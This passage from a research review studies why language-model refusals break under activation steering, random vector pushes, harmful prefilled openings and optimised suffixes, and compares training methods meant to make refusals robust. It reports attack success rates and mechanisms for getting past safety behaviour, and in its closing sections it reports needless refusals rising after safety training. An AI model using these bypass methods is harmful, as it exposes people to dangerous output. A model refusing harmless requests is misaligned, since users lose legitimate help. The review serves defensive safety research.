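In Gemma 2 9B, concept directions gave an average $p$ of 2.42 (95% interval 2.29 to 2.62), so an equal mixture needed a push about 6% larger. Random directions gave 2.03. The most demanding control, differences between randomly paired natural activations, gave 2.05. These differences have realistic statistics but represent no particular concept. Concept directions also gave values above 2 in five other models.

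A 6% advantage is small, but the measured directions may only approximate the network's real features. In a small artificial network with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4 along its features and fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the researchers tilted the directions moderately away from them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus could instead reflect general robustness, or a tendency to return activations to the range that real text produces. Whichever explanation is right, a random push should have less effect than an equally large push along a concept the network uses.

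### Circles through an activation

Finlayson and colleagues rotate activations through a full circle instead of stopping at the edge of a plateau. A block of layers $f$ turns the circle $x(\theta)$ into a closed curve $f(x(\theta))$. At each angle they measure

$$G(\theta) = \frac{\|f(x(\theta))\|}{\|x(\theta)\|}, \qquad S(\theta) = \left\|\frac{d}{d\theta} f(x(\theta))\right\|.$$

The growth $G$ is above one where the layers lengthen an activation and below one where they shorten it. The speed $S$ is how fast the output moves as the input turns, so it is low in the squeezed regions and high on the ridges between them. For example, if turning the input by 0.1 radians moves the output by 0.2, the speed is about 2.

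The speed peaked about 90° away from natural activations on either side. These activations were also in regions of modest growth, often at a small local peak. To test whether any vector would show this pattern, the researchers made three kinds of synthetic activation. They drew random directions with realistic lengths, shuffled each coordinate among real activations, and sampled from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of real activations.

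The random directions fell outside the region of modest growth. The shuffled and Gaussian vectors fell inside it, but the network shortened them at many layers, whereas it usually lengthened natural activations. This difference let Finlayson and colleagues reliably separate natural from Gaussian vectors. As the synthetic vectors passed through further layers, their growth approached that of natural activations. The researchers interpret this as error correction spread over many layers.

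Speed at a single activation did not distinguish natural vectors from synthetic ones, but speed along a circle through two activations did when the circle was followed through several layers. Speed peaked between two natural activations, forming a barrier, while two synthetic ones usually lay in the same low-speed region. Across three models, the barrier was higher for natural pairs than for Gaussian pairs in 93.8% to 98.4% of comparisons, and higher than for shuffled pairs in 98.0% to 99.6%. The layers therefore seem to keep different natural activations apart as well as compress the space around each one.

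Some of these experiments removed all the earlier text except the start-of-sequence marker. This isolates the effect of the MLPs, but it also removes most of the context that would influence a real reply.

Finlayson and colleagues found some evidence that the basins affect behaviour when they steered a Llama model from English towards Chinese. They aimed each push at the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring basin. On text from outside Wikipedia, the most likely next token was Chinese in 77.9% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed steering strength. The gain is small, but they could use the map to choose where to aim without using the model's output.

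### Moving a reply into the refusal basin

Finlayson and colleagues mapped the space around each token of Llama 3 8B Instruct's replies, with the refusal direction on one axis and a random direction on the other. When the model explained why the sky is blue, its activations lay in one basin, and many of the maps had a second, shallower basin in the direction of refusal. When it refused a request about poisoning someone, many of the maps had the activations in the refusal basin and a shallow basin on the compliant side.

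The researchers then asked about the sky again but moved the activation at the first position of the reply to the low point of the refusal basin. The model refused, and most of the activations at later positions also fell in the refusal basin, even though the researchers had not directly changed them. Steering normally applies a weaker push at every position. Here, changing only the first position was enough, which adds to the evidence that the start of a reply strongly influences the rest.

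However, this evidence is limited. The maps cover only one harmless and one harmful request, and the push followed a direction already known to cause refusal. The push also moved the model into refusal, while the question about strange tokens is whether an arbitrary disturbance can move a model out of it. A random push of the same size at the same position would help show whether reaching the basin matters or whether any large push there would disrupt the answer.

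The opening words of the refusal were already in the context and could have kept the refusal going, so the later activations don't prove that the basin kept the model refusing either. Researchers could separate the two explanations by pushing the first activation and then replacing the opening words with the start of a normal answer. If later activations still fell in the refusal basin, something other than the visible text would be maintaining the refusal.

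### What steering a refusal involves

Arditi and colleagues showed that adding the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests, and that removing it makes them answer harmful ones. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traced how the effect of such steering spreads through three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Between 8% and 11% of the connections after the steered layer were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect. Random sets of connections twice as large reproduced less than 10% in the models where they were tested.

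Cheng and colleagues also froze all the attention weights at their unsteered values, which reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83%. Steering therefore changes the information that attention heads pass on much more than where they attend. Optimised suffixes, by contrast, draw attention away from the harmful request, so a model's resistance to steering may be a poor predictor of its resistance to suffixes.

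Several vectors can control refusal. Cheng and colleagues trained refusal vectors by two other methods, and these had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another and with the standard vector. Yet the connections that carried their effects overlapped by about 90%, and each vector worked well when its effect was restricted to the connections identified for another. Different vectors can therefore act through the same mechanism. Some of the variety may also come from training, since Labunets found that more varied refusal openings spread refusal over more directions.

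Written reasoning makes steering less effective. *Beyond a Single Direction* tested this on a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused. The researchers steered it away from refusal and varied what happened to its reasoning:

| Reasoning before the answer | Steering during the answer | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
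| Original | Yes | 39% |
| Removed | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% |

The last row is the best evidence that a disturbance can keep affecting the model through the text written during it. After the researchers stopped steering, the reasoning written during steering still led the model to answer about half the requests. The 70% figure is harder to interpret because removing the reasoning might weaken refusals even without steering, and the comparison has no unsteered run without reasoning to test this.

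### The most sensitive directions

If sensitivity alone mattered, the directions in which a model's output changes most easily should be the best ones for ending a refusal. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, looked for those directions in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They defined a loss $L(v)$ that is low when a steering vector $v$ makes the model likely to start its reply with a chosen token, such as "I" for a refusal. A small change of size $\varepsilon$ along a direction $e$ gives

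$$L(v + \varepsilon e) \approx L(v) + \varepsilon\, g \cdot e + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\, e^{\top} H e,$$

where $g$ is the slope of the loss and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. The quantity $e^{\top} H e$ is the curvature along $e$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a curvature of 100 contributes 0.5 to the loss, while a curvature of 1 contributes only 0.005. Across models, layers and tasks, the largest curvature was 50 to 3,727 times the smallest.

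The researchers took an ordinary steering vector for refusal and kept only its part along the 15 sharpest directions. Although they steered towards refusal, the first-token probabilities favoured compliance in 61% to 100% of tests, depending on the model and layer. But the full replies weren't helpful answers, and at high strength 70% to 100% of them were incoherent.

Steering away from refusal also produced few harmful answers. Qwen fully complied with 2% of requests and gave incoherent partial replies to another 40%, while Llama refused every request. When the researchers removed the sharp part and used the rest of the vector, both models refused less often. The most sensitive directions therefore disrupt the model's output without reliably replacing a refusal with an answer, so a change in the first token is not enough evidence that a model has moved from refusing to complying.

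### Random pushes

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested whether adding random vectors to a model's activations could stop it from refusing. They used 100 harmful requests, none of which the models answered without an added vector. For each request, they tried 1,000 random vectors, scaled to a multiple of the average activation length. They added the same vector at nearly every position in the prompt and the reply. Another model judged whether each reply was harmful, and incoherent replies counted as safe.

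Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers in 4.6% of the combinations at a dose of 0.75 times the average activation length, and Qwen2.5 7B did so in 3.8% at a dose of 0.5. The researchers chose these doses because they largely preserved general ability. Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than 1%, so general damage is unlikely to explain its harmful answers. Larger doses lowered accuracy further.

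On one request tested at many doses, Llama's rate reached 18% at a dose of twice the average length. Falcon3 7B's rate peaked at 3% with a dose of 0.75, then fell as its replies became incoherent. A higher dose can therefore end more refusals without producing more harmful answers. Some replies counted as safe in the main figures may also have been nonsense rather than refusals, so those figures don't measure every departure from refusal.

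The researchers also tried 1,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder, most of which represent ordinary concepts. On the full set of 100 requests, these directions produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time, the same rate as random vectors applied at a different layer. In a matched test on one request, they produced harmful answers 1 to 4 percentage points more often than random vectors. Of the 1,000 directions, 817 produced a harmful answer to at least one request, but the most effective did so for only 35 of the 100.

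Random pushes don't seem to work by accidentally moving activations against the refusal direction. Korznikov and colleagues found that the autoencoder directions that produced harmful answers had almost no similarity to the refusal direction. The same should be true of random vectors. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, with any fixed direction. At a dose of 0.75, the push along the refusal direction is only about 1% of the activation's length.

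*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found a clearer role for the refusal direction. It tested vectors meant to change particular behaviours in six models and measured safety by the success rate of simple attack prompts. Some vectors raised this rate by as much as 57%, while others lowered it by up to 50%. The effect correlated with each vector's overlap with the refusal direction. Steering a Qwen model towards "self-awareness", for example, raised the success rate from 4% to 42%.

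The findings may be compatible. Some steering vectors may have large effects because they overlap with the refusal direction, while random changes to the activations may end a few per cent of refusals through a less specific disruption. The two studies also used different prompts, and a smaller change may be enough when the prompt is itself an attack.

Gu, Huang and colleagues also report in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* that safety-trained models can give unsafe responses after small internal disturbances. They track the probability of the model's original response under a disturbance, which can reveal that a refusal has become less stable even if the model still refuses.

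### How error correction and broken refusals fit together

Random vectors end some refusals even though later layers may correct disturbances, partly because the vectors are large. A random vector is almost at right angles to the activation, so doses of 0.5 and 0.75 turn a typical activation by about 27° and 37°. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim visibly changed the subject of a model's text with rotations of 20° to 30° along concept directions. Random directions are less effective, but these doses are still too large to test the effect of a small disturbance.

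The number of disturbed positions matters too, because attention averages over positions. If every position receives the same push $v$, and $W$ is the matrix that turns activations into value vectors, then

$$\sum_j \alpha_j W(x_j + v) = \sum_j \alpha_j W x_j + Wv.$$

Adding the same random vector at every position is a harsher test than adding independent noise of the same size. Ignoring the rescaling before each attention layer, the repeated vector passes through attention's weighted average at full strength. Across 50 equally weighted positions, independent noise would partly cancel, leaving about a seventh of its strength, and a vector added at only one position would be reduced to a fiftieth. The repeated vector also disturbs every new token as the model writes, leaving the model no undisturbed step in which to recover.

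Most plateau experiments push one position in an early layer, which leaves many layers to correct the disturbance. Korznikov and colleagues mostly pushed halfway through the network, which left fewer. That can't be the whole explanation for the harmful answers, though, because pushes in late layers produced far fewer of them. By then, the network may already have done most of the processing that determines whether it refuses.

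Some refusals are probably closer to a boundary than others. Random pushes made Llama give harmful answers to 13% of requests about fraud and deception, but only 0.1% of those about sexual content or economic harm. Larsen's repeated runs, which didn't disturb activations, showed a similar contrast between topics. The directions that worked also differed between requests, so a refusal's distance from a boundary may depend on the direction of the push.

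Steering for a harmless purpose can reduce this distance. *Steering Externalities* (2026) applied vectors meant to make Llama 3 8B Instruct more compliant or answer in JSON. Both kinds of vector moved some activations for harmful requests into the region occupied by those for harmless ones. The paper's maps of these activations flatten thousands of dimensions into two, which distorts distances, so they can't show how much distance remained.

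These experiments don't show whether a model returns to refusing after a disturbance ends. Korznikov and colleagues describe replies that opened with a disclaimer and then gave harmful content, which resembles escaping from a refusal. But they steered the model throughout the reply. A better test would disturb the model for a few tokens in the middle of a refusal, stop, and record whether it resumed refusing, answered the request or wrote nonsense.

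### From activations back to tokens

An experimenter can add any vector at any layer, but text can produce only some activations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single position has 50,000 possible starting vectors in a continuous space with thousands of dimensions. Earlier tokens influence what each starting vector becomes, which greatly increases the number of possible activations. Even so, adding a vector that ends a refusal may produce activations that no text could produce.

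Steering can also change the activations of the request itself, while text added after the request can't. Text passes through every layer, so the network has more opportunity to correct its effects than it has after steering at a middle layer.

Activation experiments can show which disturbances would end a refusal, but not whether strange tokens produce those disturbances. Korznikov and colleagues ended a few refusals by adding random vectors, but the random suffixes that Arditi and colleagues tested left the refusal signal high. Text can also draw attention away from a request or supply a new subject, and adding a fixed vector doesn't capture effects like these well.

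Finlayson and colleagues' growth measure could help connect the two kinds of experiment. Their natural activations came from ordinary documents, so researchers could apply the same measure to activations from random words, under-trained tokens and optimised suffixes. If these activations looked natural, that would be evidence against the idea that strange text works by moving the network outside its normal range. If they looked unnatural, researchers could check whether later layers corrected them before the model began its reply.

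## Training refusals to survive disturbance

If refusals break because safety training is shallow, training that acts later in a response should make them harder to break. Qi and colleagues' recovery training greatly reduced harmful answers after a harmful opening, but the model had been trained on that same disturbance. A model can learn to recover from one disturbance and stay just as vulnerable to others, so the most informative tests of this explanation use disturbances that the training did not include.

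### Reopening the assistant's turn

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that recovery training carries over only partly to longer harmful openings. They gave Gemma 2 9B the first 500 tokens of harmful answers, several times more than Qi and colleagues' training examples contained, and let it continue. The original model refused at most 1.3% of requests in each of four test sets, while a version with recovery training refused 47% to 61%.

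Their own method leaves the model's weights unchanged. It uses the template tokens that open an assistant turn.

1. The model writes its answer, and the software pauses it at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens.
2. At each pause, the software copies the conversation so far and adds the opening tokens of a new assistant turn.
3. The model continues the copy for up to 20 tokens.
4. If the continuation contains a refusal, the software shows the refusal and ends the answer. Otherwise it discards the copy, and the model carries on with the original.

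This raised Gemma's refusal rate to between 79% and 94% with the same 500-token openings. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell to roughly 15% or less as the harmful openings grew longer, but it was at least 90% at every length up to 2,500 tokens when the researchers added a new assistant turn.

The tokens that mark the start of a reply are among the most familiar to a chat model, because every conversation in its later training contains them. They seldom appear in the middle of an answer, so the sequence is unlikely even though the tokens are common. Their learned role explains their effect on refusals better than their unusual position does. Safety training taught the model to refuse at the start of a reply, and the tokens also remove the need to finish the previous sentence. The model starts a new reply with the harmful text in its context, rather than reversing in the middle of an answer.

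The researchers also asked whether the activations already contained the information that the answer was harmful. They took harmful and harmless answers and, every 25 tokens, recorded the activation at the last ordinary token and at an inserted template token. They then trained a classifier on each kind of activation $x$:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}},$$

where training sets the vector $w$ and the number $b$. With template tokens, the classifiers were right more than 99.5% of the time on held-out examples. With ordinary tokens, they did clearly worse in every model family. An inserted newline also revealed less than the template tokens did, so the interruption alone can't explain the difference. However, Zhang and colleagues applied this control only to the classifiers. They did not compare how often a newline and a template token lead to an actual refusal.

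The near-perfect accuracy may partly reflect one model's writing style, which a classifier could have learned to recognise. The same specially fine-tuned model wrote both the harmful answers used for training and the harmful openings in the main test. Tests with adversarial prompts are more reassuring because each model wrote its own answers. Checking Gemma's activations every 25 tokens cut the average success rate of four attacks from 76.5% to 2%, even though the classifier's training did not target those attacks.

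A model may not act on the information it has. In Ministral 8B, the classifier cut the average attack success rate from 98% to 2%, but reinserting the template tokens and waiting for a refusal cut it only to 60%. Reinserting the tokens works best in models that already refuse reliably at the start of a reply.

Further training can also weaken the signal. After 50 steps of training on harmless instructions, the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate on 100-token harmful openings fell from 90% to 10%. The classifier still caught more than 99% of these openings after 1,000 steps, but the success rate of one kind of adversarial prompt against it rose from 2% to 50% after 500 steps.

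### Recovery from any position

Lyu and colleagues argue that training models to recover from deeper points in a harmful answer is the wrong goal. In their view, a model's tendency to continue whatever it has begun, which they call autoregressive consistency, keeps a harmful answer going wherever it starts. If so, a model trained to recover from harmful openings of up to 100 tokens would still be vulnerable to harmful text that appears later.

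They tested this by cutting off refusals at random points and adding a short piece of a harmful answer. To train a model against such disturbances, they defined a margin for each partly written response $s$:

$$\Phi(s) = \ln p(\text{harmful continuation} \mid s) - \ln p(\text{refusal} \mid s).$$

If the model gives the harmful continuation a probability of 0.02 and the refusal 0.005, the margin is $\ln(0.02/0.005) = \ln 4$, or about 1.4. In practice, the method averages over tokens so that length doesn't distort the comparison. For each training example, it generates several disturbed responses, picks the one with the largest margin and trains the model to refuse from there.

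They compared this method with two others on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The figures are the shares of responses that count as harmful after 25 or 100 tokens of harmful text:

| Further training | At the start, 25 | At the start, 100 | Within a refusal, 25 | Within a refusal, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
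| Recovery from any position | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

The first row is the most relevant to the attractor description. Harmful text had about the same effect after a partial refusal as at the start. If every word of a refusal made it more stable, as every copy does in a loop, the harmful text should have had less effect after the partial refusal. The most recent text seems to outweigh the refusal before it, at least when that text is a fluent answer to the request.

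The experiment didn't test random or unrelated text in the same place, so it can't show whether any interruption would end a refusal. The scoring also counts a response as harmful if its next 50 tokens contain none of a list of refusal phrases, so nonsense would count as harmful too.

Training on harmful openings also gave some protection against disturbances within a refusal. Training on disturbances at any position protected better against those, but it was less effective against harmful openings in Gemma 2 9B, which responded harmfully in 13.8% of cases after a 25-token opening, compared with 7.1% when trained on openings alone. Each method worked best against the kind of disturbance used in training, which suggests that the models partly learned to handle those particular situations.

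The trained Llama model also resisted a different kind of attack. The success rate of optimised suffixes fell from 34.5% to 2.5%, and three methods of rewriting prompts succeeded at most 1% of the time, down from at most 7.5%. This time a separate evaluation system judged the answers. But Lyu and colleagues compared the trained model only with the original, so any additional safety training might have produced some of the gain.

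### Deciding before answering

Before the model replies, *ShallowDefend* has it assess what the user wants and whether helping could cause harm, then write "comply" or "refuse". If the first few tokens determine the rest of a response, a developer can use them to make a better decision instead of trying to spread safety training over the whole reply.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the model on a mix of harmless conversations and conversations that spread a harmful request over several turns. In one version, the reward was 1 if the final decision correctly identified the conversation as harmful or harmless and a reply followed, and 0 otherwise, so no other model had to judge the reply.

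In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the average share of safe answers over five test sets from 59.9% to 90.4%, and in Qwen3-8B from 46.1% to 93.4%. Asking the untrained models to use the same format raised it only to 66.3% and 71.8%, so much of the gain came from training. Three of the five test sets contained kinds of attacks that were absent from training. On the hardest set, which consisted of attacks written by people, Llama improved from 38.0% to 58.5% and Qwen from 22.3% to 75.2%.

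Retraining Llama with the assessment but without the decision line lowered safety on every test set, and on attacks written by people, safety fell below that of the original model. Removing the assessment lowered it much less. A written commitment therefore seems to matter more than the reasoning before it.

*ShallowDefend* also tests how the models reply when the experimenter writes the decision for them. When the decision was "refuse", even the untrained models gave safe replies in all 104 test conversations. When it was "comply", the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained ones still gave mostly safe replies. The training had changed how the models replied as well as which decision they wrote.

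Random sampling rarely moved the trained models out of refusal. In 1,248 responses per model to direct harmful requests, sampled at a range of settings, at most 0.2% of the trained models' decisions switched to "comply". The untrained Llama model switched occasionally, and about two-thirds of its replies were harmful when it did. A chance change in one word could therefore redirect the whole response, and training made that change much less likely.

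The decision to refuse does not keep the text that follows it safe indefinitely. The researchers wrote "refuse" in advance, then supplied the beginning of a harmful reply. A few tokens of that reply removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama model stayed safe for longer, then gradually became less safe as the supplied text grew. The trained Qwen model did little better than the untrained one as the text grew.

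Whether depth matters therefore depends on what the person causing the disturbance can write. If they can write only the user's messages, they have to influence the model's decision whether to refuse, and a reliable early decision may be enough to stop them. If they can also write part of the model's reply, they can bypass that decision, so the model needs to be able to recover later.

### Models that do not write from left to right

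An ordinary language model generates the tokens of a reply in order, from first to last. The weakness of later tokens could therefore come from their position in the reply or from when the model chooses them. Diffusion language models make it possible to separate these explanations because they can choose a token near the end of a reply before one at the beginning. They start with a row of blanks and, at each step, predict a token for every blank but keep only some of the predictions.

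Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, repeated Qi and colleagues' comparison on LLaDA, an open diffusion model. Using harmful answers to 150 requests, they compared two chat versions with the base model as the blanks were filled in one of three orders: left to right, most confident prediction first, or random. In all three, the chat models differed from the base model most in the first few steps, and the difference soon faded. Safety training can therefore be shallow even in a model that doesn't write from left to right.

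Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Token Positions* that position still matters. They wrote a short refusal into the blank reply before the first step and varied only its place. The base LLaDA model gave harmful answers to 86% of requests without the refusal, 8% with it at the start, and 42% with it three-quarters of the way through. They also tested the reverse by writing a phrase of agreement into the chat version's reply. The chat version normally gave harmful answers to 1% of requests, but the share rose to 94% with the phrase at the start and 30% with it three-quarters of the way through.

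In all of these cases, the text was in place before the model generated any other token, so timing can't explain the difference between positions. The difference probably comes from the training examples. Refusals normally come at the start of a reply, and about 97% of the chat model's safe replies to direct harmful requests followed the same stock pattern. A diffusion model can learn to put refusals at the start even though it could write them anywhere.

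Unsafe answers often came close to refusals. In 98% of the chat version's unsafe answers, a token associated with refusal was the top prediction for some early position at some step. But the model kept such a token in only 4% of unsafe answers, compared with 98% of safe ones. The refusal signal lasted an average of 7 consecutive steps in unsafe answers and 21 in safe ones. The first 98% figure may be too high, because the method for finding refusal tokens can also select ordinary words. For Dream, another diffusion model, the list included "really" and "information".

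If refusals fail because the signal fades too soon, fixing a refusal token in place while the signal is strong should help. Wang and colleagues did this whenever the signal lasted three consecutive steps and was stronger than the signs of compliance. On one set of harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers fell from 28.8% to 23.3% in LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% in Dream. The small gain in LLaDA suggests that fading signals explain only some of its failures, or that the rule misses many of them.

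Jeung and colleagues changed the training instead. They blanked out random parts of harmful answers and trained the model to fill every blank with the token that marks the end of a text. In safe answers, the model had to restore the original words. If $y_i$ is the original token at blank $i$, the training target is

$$y_i^{*} = \begin{cases} \text{end-of-text token} & \text{if the answer is harmful,} \\ y_i & \text{if the answer is safe.} \end{cases}$$

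The share of blanks varied from almost none to all, so training covered refusals at every stage of writing. After this training, the model's predictions stayed far from the base model's throughout harmful answers, in all three orders. Because the researchers changed the training but not how the model writes, this result is good evidence that shallowness comes largely from the training examples.

The method worked best against an attack that asks the model to fill gaps in a harmful text, which closely resembles the training data. In LLaDA, that attack's success rate fell from 82.9% to 1.3%. The method also helped with unfamiliar disturbances, though less. The success rates of two prompt-rewriting attacks that the training did not include fell from 77.5% to 12.3% and from 56.5% to 16.7%. Training on ordinary refusals, using harmful requests from the same dataset, lowered them only to 65.4%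 and 41.7%.

### An unfamiliar token as a refusal

The end-of-text token is familiar to the model and already signals that nothing more should follow. To test whether this matters, Jeung and colleagues trained the model to fill harmful gaps with other tokens. One was a symbol the model had never seen in training, so it was out-of-distribution in the strictest sense. The others were the common word "the" and the rarer "claim".

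| Refusal marker | First rewriting attack | Second rewriting attack | Gap-filling attack | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-text token | 12.5% | 17.5% | 1.3% | 63.2 |
| Unseen symbol | 13.8% | 17.5% | 3.1% | 60.5 |
| "the" | 15.0% | 18.8% | 3.1% | 55.7 |
| "claim" | 13.8% | 19.4% | 1.9% | 55.3 |

All four markers gave similar protection, so a token can serve as a refusal whether or not it is familiar to the model. The choice of marker had more effect on the model's other abilities. The ordinary words lowered the general knowledge score the most, perhaps because the model also uses them in normal text. The unseen symbol had no other use, but it still lowered the score slightly compared with the end-of-text token.

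This experiment shows that a token with no learned meaning has no fixed effect on refusals, and that a model can even be trained to produce such a token as its refusal. It can't show what happens when someone inserts an unseen token into a prompt, because it concerns tokens that the model learns to produce.

### Needless refusals

A model that refused every request would pass all of these safety tests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can push a model in that direction. The harmful requests in the training data also contain harmless wording, and the model learns to treat some of it as a reason to refuse. Stronger training on the same examples may also strengthen these false cues.

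*ShallowDefend* had the clearest drawback, an increase in needless refusals. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process, these rose from 10.0% to 20.4% in Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% in Qwen. On a second set of this kind, they rose from 30.0% to 54.4% in Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% in Qwen. Some of the added safety therefore came from refusing more readily in general.

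Jeung and colleagues found no needless refusals on XSTest after their training, but a harder test gave mixed results. On 70 long prompts that look harmful but are safe, the share that LLaDA answered fell from 55.7% to 47.1%, while the share that LLaDA-1.5, a later version, answered rose from 45.7% to 54.3%. Lyu and colleagues mixed ordinary instructions into their training to preserve helpfulness, but they don't report testing for needless refusals, so their method's low rates of harmful responses could partly reflect more refusals of all kinds of requests.

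Reopening the assistant's turn appears to stop few answers wrongly. In Gemma, the check wrongly stopped at most 0.6% of answers on each of seven standard benchmarks and 6.2% on XSTest. The classifier wrongly stopped 0.4% on XSTest. These figures exclude the original Gemma model's own refusals. It refused 14% of the XSTest prompts, and a check that can only stop answers can't reduce that rate.

Developers can also start safety training earlier. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text. Before any training on conversations, this reduced the success rate of one set of attacks from 9.9% to 2.9%, and a variant with added hints reduced it to 1.0%. Early safety training can also cause needless refusals. SafeLM, an earlier model used for comparison in the paper, refused to describe a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style on the grounds that the style was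 inappropriate.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training refusals in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models: example refusals, examples with written safety reasoning, and preferences between answers. The choice of method affected how the models computed refusals internally, and the examples with reasoning produced a distinct pattern in all three model families. But no method spread refusal beyond a few fragile components while also preserving general ability and keeping the behaviour easy to correct with small edits.
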